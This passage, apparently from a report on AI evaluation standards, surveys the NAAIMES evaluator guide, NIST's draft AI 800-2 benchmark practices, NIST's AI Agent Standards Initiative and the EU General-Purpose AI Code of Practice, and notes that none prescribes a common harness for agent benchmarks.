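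NAAIMES also asks evaluators to keep complete logs and to record the model version, the service that ran it, the version of the evaluation code and all relevant settings. These records would have filled many of the gaps that Batzner and colleagues found in published results. But the guide excludes tests of agents. It says many of its practices apply to them anyway, and refers readers elsewhere for advice on harnesses, isolated environments and reliability.

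One of those references is the draft NIST AI 800-2, which covers agent systems as well as language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as a set of preliminary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released the draft in January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. The July guide from NAAIMES still links to that first draft. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points to the responding researchers' own findings on the reliability of agents.

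CAISI also works on agent protocols. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, supports industry-led standards, helps remove barriers to common protocols, and funds research on how agents can prove their identity to people and each other. This could help a hotel check that a booking request came from the travel company's booker. The initiative includes security evaluations, but its published aims don't include a common harness or scoring rule for agent benchmarks.

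NIST describes both its benchmark practices and its planned guidelines for agents as voluntary, and the NAAIMES guide is advice for evaluators. The closest thing to a requirement is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to NAAIMES, model evaluations under the code must show internal validity (the test measures what it claims to measure), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can repeat it). The code is not a statute, and none of the three requirements prescribes a harness or a trace format. One company could meet them by testing a model in a reference harness and another by testing a complete team of agents, and their scores would still belong to different classes.
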